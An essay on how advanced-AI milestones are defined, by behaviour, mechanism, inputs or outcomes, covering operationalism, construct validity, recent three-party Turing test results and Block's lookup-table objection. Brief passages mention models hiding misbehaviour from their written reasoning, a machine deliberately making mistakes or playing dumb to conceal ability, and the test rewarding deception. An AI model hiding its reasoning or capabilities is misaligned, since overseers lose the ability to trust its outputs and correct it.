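# Defining advanced AI milestones by behaviour or by mechanism, and why the choice matters

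## Behaviour, mechanism and operational definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human cognitive ability in most domains. Researchers, companies and governments use both terms as milestones, points at which they expect something important to change, but they disagree about where those points lie. Pei Wang observes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that even the working definitions of plain "AI" differ in substance, and some contradict each other. The disagreement matters in practice because some contracts, laws and company policies attach a payment or a duty to a milestone, and somebody then has to decide whether a given system has reached it.

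Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition alone. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper checked this claim against five families of definition, using the same evidence from 2024 and 2025 for each. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions that grade systems on a ladder of capabilities, profile them against the range of human abilities, or measure how efficiently they learn new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so another judge might get somewhat different results.

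### Four things to define by

Suppose a city wants to mark the day when a machine can drive. It could use a behavioural definition, which depends only on what a system does or can do, and count the first car that passes the road test for human learners. It could use a mechanistic definition, which concerns how a system works, such as its architecture, its way of learning, or the processes that produce its answers. For example, it could require the car to steer by predicting what other road users will do, which would exclude a car that replays a memorised route. The city could also use an input proxy, a measurable ingredient that stands in for the ability, and count any car whose software had trained on a billion miles of driving. Or it could use an outcome definition, which depends on effects in the world, and wait until driverless cars carried a tenth of its taxi passengers.

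These would probably give four different dates. A car that has memorised a route might pass the road test if the examiner always takes the same streets. A car trained for a billion miles might still drive badly, and one that drives superbly might carry no passengers because the city has banned it.

The debate over AGI includes all four kinds of definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a behavioural one, an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper contrasts this with an outcome definition that OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered, under which AGI is AI that can generate $100 billion. Wang's own definition is mechanistic, since it equates intelligence with adaptation by a system with insufficient knowledge and resources. Some laws use an input proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model.

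*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) presents the AGI debate as a choice between process and performance and sides with process, partly because performance definitions give engineers no guidance on what to build. That is a fair objection for engineers, but courts and regulators have to classify systems that other people have already built, and a definition that leaves the architecture open may be better for that purpose.

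### What intelligence is, and how one can tell

People often confuse the question of what general intelligence is with the question of what counts as evidence that a system has it. Doctors distinguish the corresponding questions about malaria. The disease is an infection with a parasite, and fever is a sign that a patient may have it.

They do so partly because most of the evidence is behaviour. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that an outsider can perceive an agent's intelligence only through what the agent does, and that published definitions rarely discuss the mechanism behind it. The limit on what outsiders can perceive applies more to people than to software, because engineers can record software's inner workings. People can easily go from relying on behaviour as evidence to concluding that intelligence is the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's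 *Behaviorism* describes the same inference about belief, from the fact that behaviour gives us grounds for ascribing a belief to someone to the view that believing consists in behaving.

Analytical behaviourists take that step, holding that to believe it is raining is to have certain tendencies, such as taking an umbrella when leaving the house. But someone who enjoys singing in the rain may hold the belief and leave the umbrella behind, and a skilled actor can produce all the behaviour of pain without feeling any. No list of behaviour fits the mental state unless it also mentions the person's other beliefs and desires, which the behaviourist wanted to do without. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers an objection about causes even stronger. We explain a man's jealous behaviour by his jealousy. If his jealousy is just his tendency to behave that way, it cannot cause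 that tendency, because nothing causes itself.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role: what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it affects other inner states. In a deliberately simple example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce wincing, anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire to be out of that state. Some kind of nerve activity may play this role in people. On this account, if a silicon state played it in an android, the android would be in pain too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps, because anything that traps or kills mice is a mousetrap.

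Functionalism therefore lies between defining minds by behaviour and defining them by physical make-up. Two systems might give identical answers but reach them through different inner states, which matters to a functionalist but not to a behaviourist. A functionalist would also treat two systems with the same inner organisation alike, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. So a "mechanistic" definition of AGI can require a kind of organisation, which a computer could have, or a kind of material, which it could not.

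The level at which a property is described can greatly affect conclusions about which systems have it. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) examine this for consciousness, which is a different property from intelligence. They distinguish five levels, from outward behaviour through computation to the living organism in its environment. In their illustrative calculations, the credence that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, and the choice of critical level affected it as much as the interpretation of the evidence did.

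### Defining by mechanism, testing by behaviour

Someone who defines intelligence by mechanism can still test for it by watching behaviour. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) propose to do both in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They call two systems "weakly equivalent" if they produce the same outputs. "Hard" equivalence is much stricter and requires the same algorithm running on the same basic architecture. They set this standard aside because a language model and a brain are unlikely to meet it and don't need to. Under their own standard, "strong" equivalence, two systems must share seven features of process, including trial and revision, staying with uncertainty, judging which problems are worth pursuing, and being changed by the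 work.

The test is a "process audit", which scores a solver's whole process instead of the answer alone, so two solvers who reach the same answer can receive different scores. One probe poses a problem that is worded as if it had a single answer but doesn't give enough information to determine one, and scores whether the solver notices. Another repeats a problem in a later session, with the stored record of the earlier session removed, to see whether the solver has learned anything from its failures.

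A language model called Centaur seemed to make decisions the way people do until further behavioural tests, chosen with mechanism in mind, revealed a difference. Its developers trained it further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and on new tasks it predicts people's choices better than models designed for those tasks. But Richardson and colleagues report that it often goes on fitting those choices when experimenters delete the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean.

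The audit is still a proposal, and it has a weakness that its inventors partly document. A system might learn to display a process, just as it learned to display answers. Models' written reasoning often fails to reflect the computation that produced the answer, and training that grades the reasoning can teach a model to omit its misbehaviour from what it writes.

### Operationalism

Operationalism applies the behaviourist's approach to scientific concepts in general, holding that a concept means no more than the procedure that measures it. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied materials under high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. All known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to know what pressure he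 had reached.

Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, explained operational definitions using the example of length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod up to the mark, and counts the repetitions. On this view, the concept of length consists only of those operations. To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor sights along beams of light and calculates lengths from angles. These are different operations, so strictly speaking they define a different concept, which should have its own name. Physicists use the same word for both because, within the limits of their experiments, the two methods have given the same numbers.

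Operational definitions are attractive in AI because, if "intelligent" means "passes this test", people can settle whether a machine is intelligent by testing it instead of arguing. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game, which Aguilera Briones reads as an operational substitute of this kind.

The standard objection to operational definitions is that two procedures could then never measure the same thing. The philosopher Carl Hempel complained in 1966 that science would end up with an endless multitude of lengths and temperatures, when one of its aims is a simple and unified account of nature. Bridgman held that unity has to be demonstrated rather than assumed, which is more reasonable than the caricature of his view. Donald Gillies pressed an objection in 1972 that is more serious for AI. If the test defines the concept,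 the test is valid by convention, and nobody can ask whether it is any good. A program that had memorised the answers to an intelligence test would therefore be intelligent. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his remark equating meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context.

In practice, people criticise measuring procedures, and they did so long before they had a theory to base the criticism on. The eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood needed to measure the temperature of kilns hot enough to melt glass thermometers, so he built a scale based on the shrinkage of clay. Converted to Fahrenheit, it gave 21,877 degrees for his air-furnace. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could not be as far above red heat as Wedgwood's scale implied. Daniell could argue this without a rival thermometer because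 he relied only on a working knowledge of fires and crucibles.

A softer view has outlasted the doctrine. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that such definitions specify a concept "partially and temporarily", by naming the indicators that a scientist will rely on for now. Scientists can revise these definitions when the indicators no longer match what they were chosen to measure. A definition in a contract or statute is harder to revise. For the purposes of that document, "AGI" means whatever the clause stipulates until the parties or the legislature amend it. Gillies's objection then becomes a question about drafting, namely whether the clause picks out the systems that its drafters were worried about or hoping for.

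### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave psychologists a way to judge a test without a perfect measure to compare it with. A construct is an attribute, such as anxiety, that psychologists suppose people have and reveal in their test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users take it to measure. Cronbach and Meehl thought construct validity is at issue whenever no single measure is fully adequate to define the quality being tested, which is plainly the case for general intelligence.

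Their method is to place the construct in a network of laws and test the predictions that follow. Suppose scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with vocational aims or social class. Ambition now looks unlikely and anxiety more likely, though no single result proves it. The studies yield an estimate of how far X measures anxiety, which is always open to revision.

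This also explains how two procedures can measure the same quantity. No instrument measures both the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, but physicists call both "temperature" because one body of theory connects them. The standard of measurement can also change. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved so much more regular that people trusted them over touch. Aguilera Briones takes a position similar to Bridgman's on AGI, writing of three prominent measures that "These are not three estimates of one quantity." Cronbach and Meehl would test that claim by asking whether the scores rise and fall together across many systems and whether any theory explains why.

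Intelligence tests rely on correlations observed in people, and these may not hold for machines. Exams designed for people can raise a similar problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks (standard tests with fixed tasks and scoring) for language models. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

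### Five questions for any definition

A definition that people act on has a threshold, the line that a system must cross to meet it, and often a trigger, a rule that attaches a consequence to crossing. Five questions bring out how it will work:

1. What does it specify: behaviour, mechanism, inputs or outcomes?
2. What evidence decides whether a system has met it?
3. How can it raise a false alarm, or miss?
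4. Who can game it?
5. What does it set off?

Testers have long worried about gaming. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the rule that a test remains valid if coaching for it also improves pupils' schoolwork, but was a poor measure if coaching improves only their test-taking. AI developers are in the coach's position. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a benchmark makes performance an explicit target for optimisation. It sets two conditions for treating a high score as a sign of wider ability: the model must not have trained on the test data, and it must have learned the concepts being tested. People who write a definition can also game it by drawing the line where it suits them, so Aguilera Briones would audit who wrote a definition, who profits from how it is applied and who may revise it.

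Suppose a law requires an outside safety review of any model that scores at least 80 out of 100 on a test of hacking skill. Of 100 models, 10 could carry out a serious attack, and 8 of those 10 reach the threshold. So do 9 of the 90 harmless models. The law therefore triggers 17 reviews, and 9 of them are false alarms, meaning reviews of harmless models. The 2 dangerous models that scored below 80 are misses. The test classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly, but most of its alarms are false because harmless models are so much more common. If the threshold is raised to 90, and 5 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones still reach it, false alarms drop from 9 to 2 and misses rise from 2 to 5.

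Where to put the line depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Chandaria and colleagues argue that wrongly treating a system as conscious could divert resources and rights from people and obstruct safety testing. They consider it potentially worse to wrongly deny that a system is conscious, because vast numbers of copied systems could then suffer without legal protection. In the hacking example, if crossing the line triggers a week-long review, 80 is the better threshold, because catching three more dangerous models is worth seven more needless reviews. If the law instead banned every model that crossed the line, a threshold of 80 would remove nine harmless products from the market, compared with two at 90, and the legislature might well prefer 90 or a better test.

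## The Turing test

The best-known proposal for recognising a thinking machine relies on conversation alone. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and computer pioneer, asked whether machines can think. He argued that if ordinary usage fixes what "think" means, an opinion poll could settle the matter, which he found absurd. So he replaced the question with one about a parlour game.

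### The imitation game

In Turing's original game, an interrogator must work out which of two hidden people, known only as X and Y, is the man and which is the woman. They communicate by typed messages so that voices give nothing away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for instance by claiming to have a woman's haircut of the time. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as in the original game. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?"

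In the version that became standard, the machine's opponent may be a man or a woman, and the interrogator has to say which player is human. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, a player declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a chess problem, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, giving 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing may or may not have intended the error, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it. A machine might therefore have to hide an ability in order to play well.

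Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000. Many people have nevertheless treated it as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools interrogators in 30% of games. Turing did not say how long a game had to last or how many games a machine had to play.

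In *The Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) describes two other ways of scoring. Some researchers compare the machine's win rate with the 50% expected by chance. Others use the game with the man and the woman as the baseline, and ask whether interrogators are wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

### Did Turing offer a definition?

On the operationalist reading, Turing defined thinking as doing well in the imitation game. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes the cognitive scientist Robert French's 1996 statement of this view: "what acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent."

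This reading gets some support from Turing's reply to what he called the argument from consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written the sonnet. Turing replied that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would apply to people, so each of us could doubt that anyone else thinks. Turing wrote that we avoid this dispute through "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most of his critics to accept his test rather than doubt every mind but their own.

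Turing compared the game to an oral exam, in which an examiner finds out whether a pupil understands something or has only learned it by rote. In his example, the examiner suggests changing "a summer's day" in a sonnet to "a winter's day", which would scan just as well. The pupil objects that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep giving answers like that, Jefferson would not call it "an easy contrivance".

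The reply works against someone who demands certainty. A more modest critic can answer that we have an extra reason to credit other people with minds, since they are built like us and a computer is not. Turing accepted that there are mysteries about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve them before answering his question.

As a definition, though, the game is open to Gillies's objection to operationalism, which the philosopher Ned Block raised against this reading in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block also imagined a machine that most people would not call intelligent, but that passes by looking up every reply in a vast table.

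Turing's own words also count against reading the test as a definition of thinking. He conceded that a machine might think, but in a way so different from a person that it would lose the game. In a 1952 radio discussion he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking", and that if he had to, he could say little more than that it was a sort of buzzing in his head. Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, doing well in the game was enough to show that a machine thinks, but a machine that did badly might also think. A definition based on the game would have to count any machine that did badly as not thinking.

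The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that a pass is inductive evidence that a machine thinks. We believe that other people think because this is part of a theory that explains their actions by supposing that certain processes go on inside them. A machine's conversation could support the same theory about the machine. Later findings could still overturn a pass, such as the discovery that a person had been controlling the machine remotely. Moor later defended the test on these grounds and rejected the view that it is an operational definition.

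The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that such evidence varies in strength. Success in many long games against skilled interrogators should raise our confidence much more than success in one short game against a novice.

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, also rejects Moor's reading. In the 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody may go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. Proudfoot's own reading starts from a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He described a chess version of the game, in which a poor player must tell whether the opponent is another poor player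 or someone working through a program on paper.

On Proudfoot's account, a machine thinks if an average interrogator, free to ask about anything, responds to it as something that thinks. She compares this with the view that a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. She also points out that the game is scored on the interrogator's verdict, which would be a roundabout method if the aim were to measure the machine's behaviour.

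The 1948 remark is about when we regard something as intelligent, and one can accept it while holding that we are sometimes wrong. So the texts do not require Proudfoot's reading, though they do rule out a strict definition. Moor's reading is the safest for anyone using the test as a milestone, because it allows that a machine could pass without being intelligent.

### Early claims of a pass

In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and some people announced that it had passed the Turing test. That claim makes sense only if Turing's forecast was a pass mark. A program called PC Therapist had fooled 50% of judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did even better in 2011. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses all three results because the trials were very small and gave no strong grounds for predicting how an average interrogator would do.

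*Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games and in only 60% of games against a bot. But a player with a single partner can't compare a human with a machine, and one who tends to answer "human" will miss most of the bots. Turing worried about the opposite bias when he described a single-partner version in 1952. He said that jurors afraid of looking foolish might answer "machine" every time without proper consideration.

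### The three-party experiment

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) avoided both biases by having each interrogator question a human and a machine at once. They released their first results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human and gave a reason. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

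The machine was one of four systems. Three were large language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama 3.1. The fourth was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that interrogators could identify a weak chatbot as a machine.

They gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

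| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. With the persona prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama fell significantly below that rate in either group, so both passed by the standard Jones and Bergen had set in advance. GPT-4.5 scored significantly above chance, meaning interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. A perfect imitator of an average person would score 50%. Jones and Bergen's explanation for the higher score is that the test compares a witness's behaviour with the interrogator's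 idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can match that idea better than a real person does.

ELIZA's score is a reason to be wary of the 30% mark, which Goostman became famous for passing. ELIZA would have passed it too with two more wins in its 73 games with Prolific participants.

### What the persona prompt changed

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. The prompt, a paragraph about slang and shyness, changed the model's manner but not its knowledge or ability to reason. If the score measured intelligence, the prompt should not have raised it so much.

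The lowest scores are just as hard to reconcile with the idea that the test measures intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl would expect a valid test to rank more capable systems above less capable ones, yet GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

The questions asked help to explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was linguistic style. Not knowing something could make a witness seem human, and verdicts that cited a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Turing expected a machine to fake mistakes in arithmetic, and a modern model has to feign ignorance of much more. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, and that in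 1950 a lack of intelligence was the biggest obstacle to seeming human.

Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They add that a machine can't win a three-party game just by seeming plausible, because it has to seem more human than the person it competes against. These are good arguments that the system can pass, but they do less to show that passing takes intelligence. Jones and Bergen accept that even strong models could not easily work out for themselves which behaviour would look human.

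The gap is also an early example of a problem with elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do in a test. A tester who tried only the minimal prompt would have reported that GPT-4.5 scores below chance. Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The person who writes the prompt can therefore strongly influence the result.

The result also depends on the pass mark. With the minimal prompt, interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 64% of games, which is within Turing's forecast of no more than 70% but still better than guessing. The choice of judges matters as well. With the same prompt, GPT-4.5 scored significantly below chance with the undergraduates but not with the Prolific group. The students may have had an advantage because they could ask fellow students about campus life.

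### Longer games and another language

Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which every game lasted 15 minutes, because five minutes is not much time to question anyone. The study included 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, and the typical conversation was nearly three times as long as before. It used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama 3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time did not help them against the language models. The study left out the minimal prompt, so it doesn't show whether the gap between prompts would persist in a longer conversation.

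Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and ran the test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, partly because its training data would have contained much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They also asked the model to write its own persona prompt, to reduce their own influence on its performance. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

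The model passed under the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had registered beforehand, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. However, this rule makes passing easier when there are fewer games. Judges who could spot the human six times in ten might easily have produced the same result in a sample this small. Jones and Bergen's much larger study is better evidence, especially since its interrogators reliably identified ELIZA as a machine.

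The Finnish study gives more detail on how judges go wrong. In 23 of the 178 rounds of questions, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. The judge was right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Colloquial language misled the judges because they did not expect a machine to be able to use it. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a language model knew the sport's slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, in front of particular judges. Results may therefore change as people learn what machines can do, even if the machines stay the same.

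The test would also miss some intelligent systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. An interrogator could identify it by asking whether it was a machine.

### What passing set off

No known law, contract or company safety policy attached consequences to passing the Turing test, so nobody had to pay, stop or report anything when language models passed it. Some people have since cited the result as evidence that AGI has arrived. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but people still dispute whether machines think, even though language models have passed his test.

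Critics have long complained that the Turing test encourages deception. In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Gonçalves (2025) attributes this complaint largely to a later reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, and argues that a close reading of Turing's 1950 paper does not support it. Whatever Turing intended, the game as researchers now run it rewards a machine for convincing people of something false. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen warns of bots that talk people into giving away their social security numbers. That danger hardly depends on whether the machine thinks. These experiments could be more useful to a legislator deciding when to require chatbots to identify themselves than to one trying to determine whether AGI has arrived.

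## The lookup-table objection

Human judges make mistakes, but Ned Block argued that even a perfect judge would not repair the Turing test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he refined the behavioural definition of intelligence as far as he could, then described an unintelligent machine that satisfies it. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he called psychologism.

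### The definition Block attacked

Block started from the operationalist reading of the Turing test. A system might pass by luck or fail because of a power cut, so he replaced passing with a disposition to pass. He then replaced the judge's verdict with a requirement that replies be "sensible", because a judge might reject an intelligent machine for its mechanical style or accept a mindless one. Even ELIZA had won people over. Its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence.

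His last change was from a disposition to a capacity. An intelligent machine might play dumb because it believes showing its intelligence is against its interests. It has no disposition to answer well, but it still has the capacity.

The resulting definition of conversational intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. This avoids the objection about the skilled actor, because it is hard to see how someone without intelligence could fake it perfectly in answer to any question.

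### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's counterexample starts with every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so there are enormously but finitely many of these. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.

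The machine stores these conversations and searches them. When the interrogator types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for an hour.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type, so it meets the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun.

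*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) points out that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched such a machine in 1956. They thought that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not match our usual concept of it.

One might object that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He replies that the ordinary concept already lets us revise our judgment when we learn how someone produces their behaviour. Suppose Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. We think he is a genius until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. We then stop thinking so, even though his moves were as good as they seemed.

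Block's argument does not depend on the copying. He holds that the table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without programmers. He thinks the machine lacks "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this richness is.

His conclusion is therefore modest. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work very differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing answers and leaves many others open. It would support adding "without looking up stored answers" to a definition of AGI, but not requiring a brain-like architecture.

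Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects even the modest conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is difficult to maintain during the hour, because the machine is designed to give only sensible replies. After the hour, it has no stored replies left. Block answers that people have limits too, since no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

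### How large the table would be

Block's rough calculation starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller and colleagues that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. This gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

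He also describes a smaller machine, which stores one reply to each remark instead of every sensible alternative. The total then depends only on the interrogator's 50 sentences and falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰, which is still far too many to store. After just six remarks from the interrogator, the machine would need 10⁹⁰ replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, approached the problem from the other end and calculated how long a test the largest possible table could pass. He assumed that people talk at 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to roughly 17 bits a second. Each extra second then multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. If the table needs at least one bit for each conversation, a store of N bits can last for at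 most

T = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber used an extremely generous figure for N, the number of bits the universe could hold if every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, stored one bit. This gives roughly 10¹⁸⁴ bits and a test of about 37 seconds. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

Even this limit is too high, because the machine has to fetch its replies during the test and no signal travels faster than light. Most of a universe-sized memory would be too far away to use. Allowing for this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds. Shieber concludes that an exchange this short cannot count as a Turing test, and that the objection therefore fails.

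### Whether an impossible machine matters

Block anticipated this reply. His argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a definition of "life" included paper clips, we could reject it without having a better one. Similarly, one conceivable system that has the behavioural capacity but lacks intelligence shows that the two are different.

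He also tried to make the machine more feasible. He suggested that the whole table might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible. The machine could also restrict itself to Basic English, which has 850 words, and combine a smaller table with conversational tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, argues that tricks are against the rules and that the table has to be exhaustive. That seems right. Everyone agrees that the original machine is stupid because its processing is simple, but once a program composes some of its replies, we have to know how it does so before dismissing it.

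Block and Shieber disagree less than the title of Shieber's 2014 paper suggests. In his 2007 paper, Shieber accepts that Block's lookup-table machine is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test is therefore not logically sufficient for intelligence. He defends the test as a practical criterion with a very small chance of error.

Block's machine refutes the definition he attacked because a philosophical definition has to fit every conceivable case. A milestone threshold in a contract or statute has to sort only the systems that somebody might build, so its drafters can ignore a false positive from a machine larger than the universe.

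### Adding limits on memory and time

An obvious repair to the definition is to limit the machine's resources. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett pressed Block to add such a condition. Shieber's version requires the system to converse sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

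The new condition excludes the table. Block answers first that his opponents have now conceded the main point, because they have restricted how the system produces its replies. He also thinks the condition is hard to state. Requiring a system only to postpone the explosion for long enough might admit some variant of his machine, but requiring it to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude people, whose minds may also only postpone it.

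Block is right about the concession, but it is small, because anyone can check the size of a computer's memory without knowing how its program works. A long test can even replace that check. On Shieber's figures, a table the size of the Earth could store replies for only about 25 seconds of conversation, so any smaller machine that can handle an hour of unrestricted conversation must be composing at least some of its replies.

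Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that to extend the objection from the table to practical programs, a critic would have to show that every program that passes the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the test's length. The table would then be essentially the best one can do. Language models are strong evidence against this exponential growth. Interrogators judged Llama 3.1 to be the human in about half of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, and the model fits on an ordinary hard drive.

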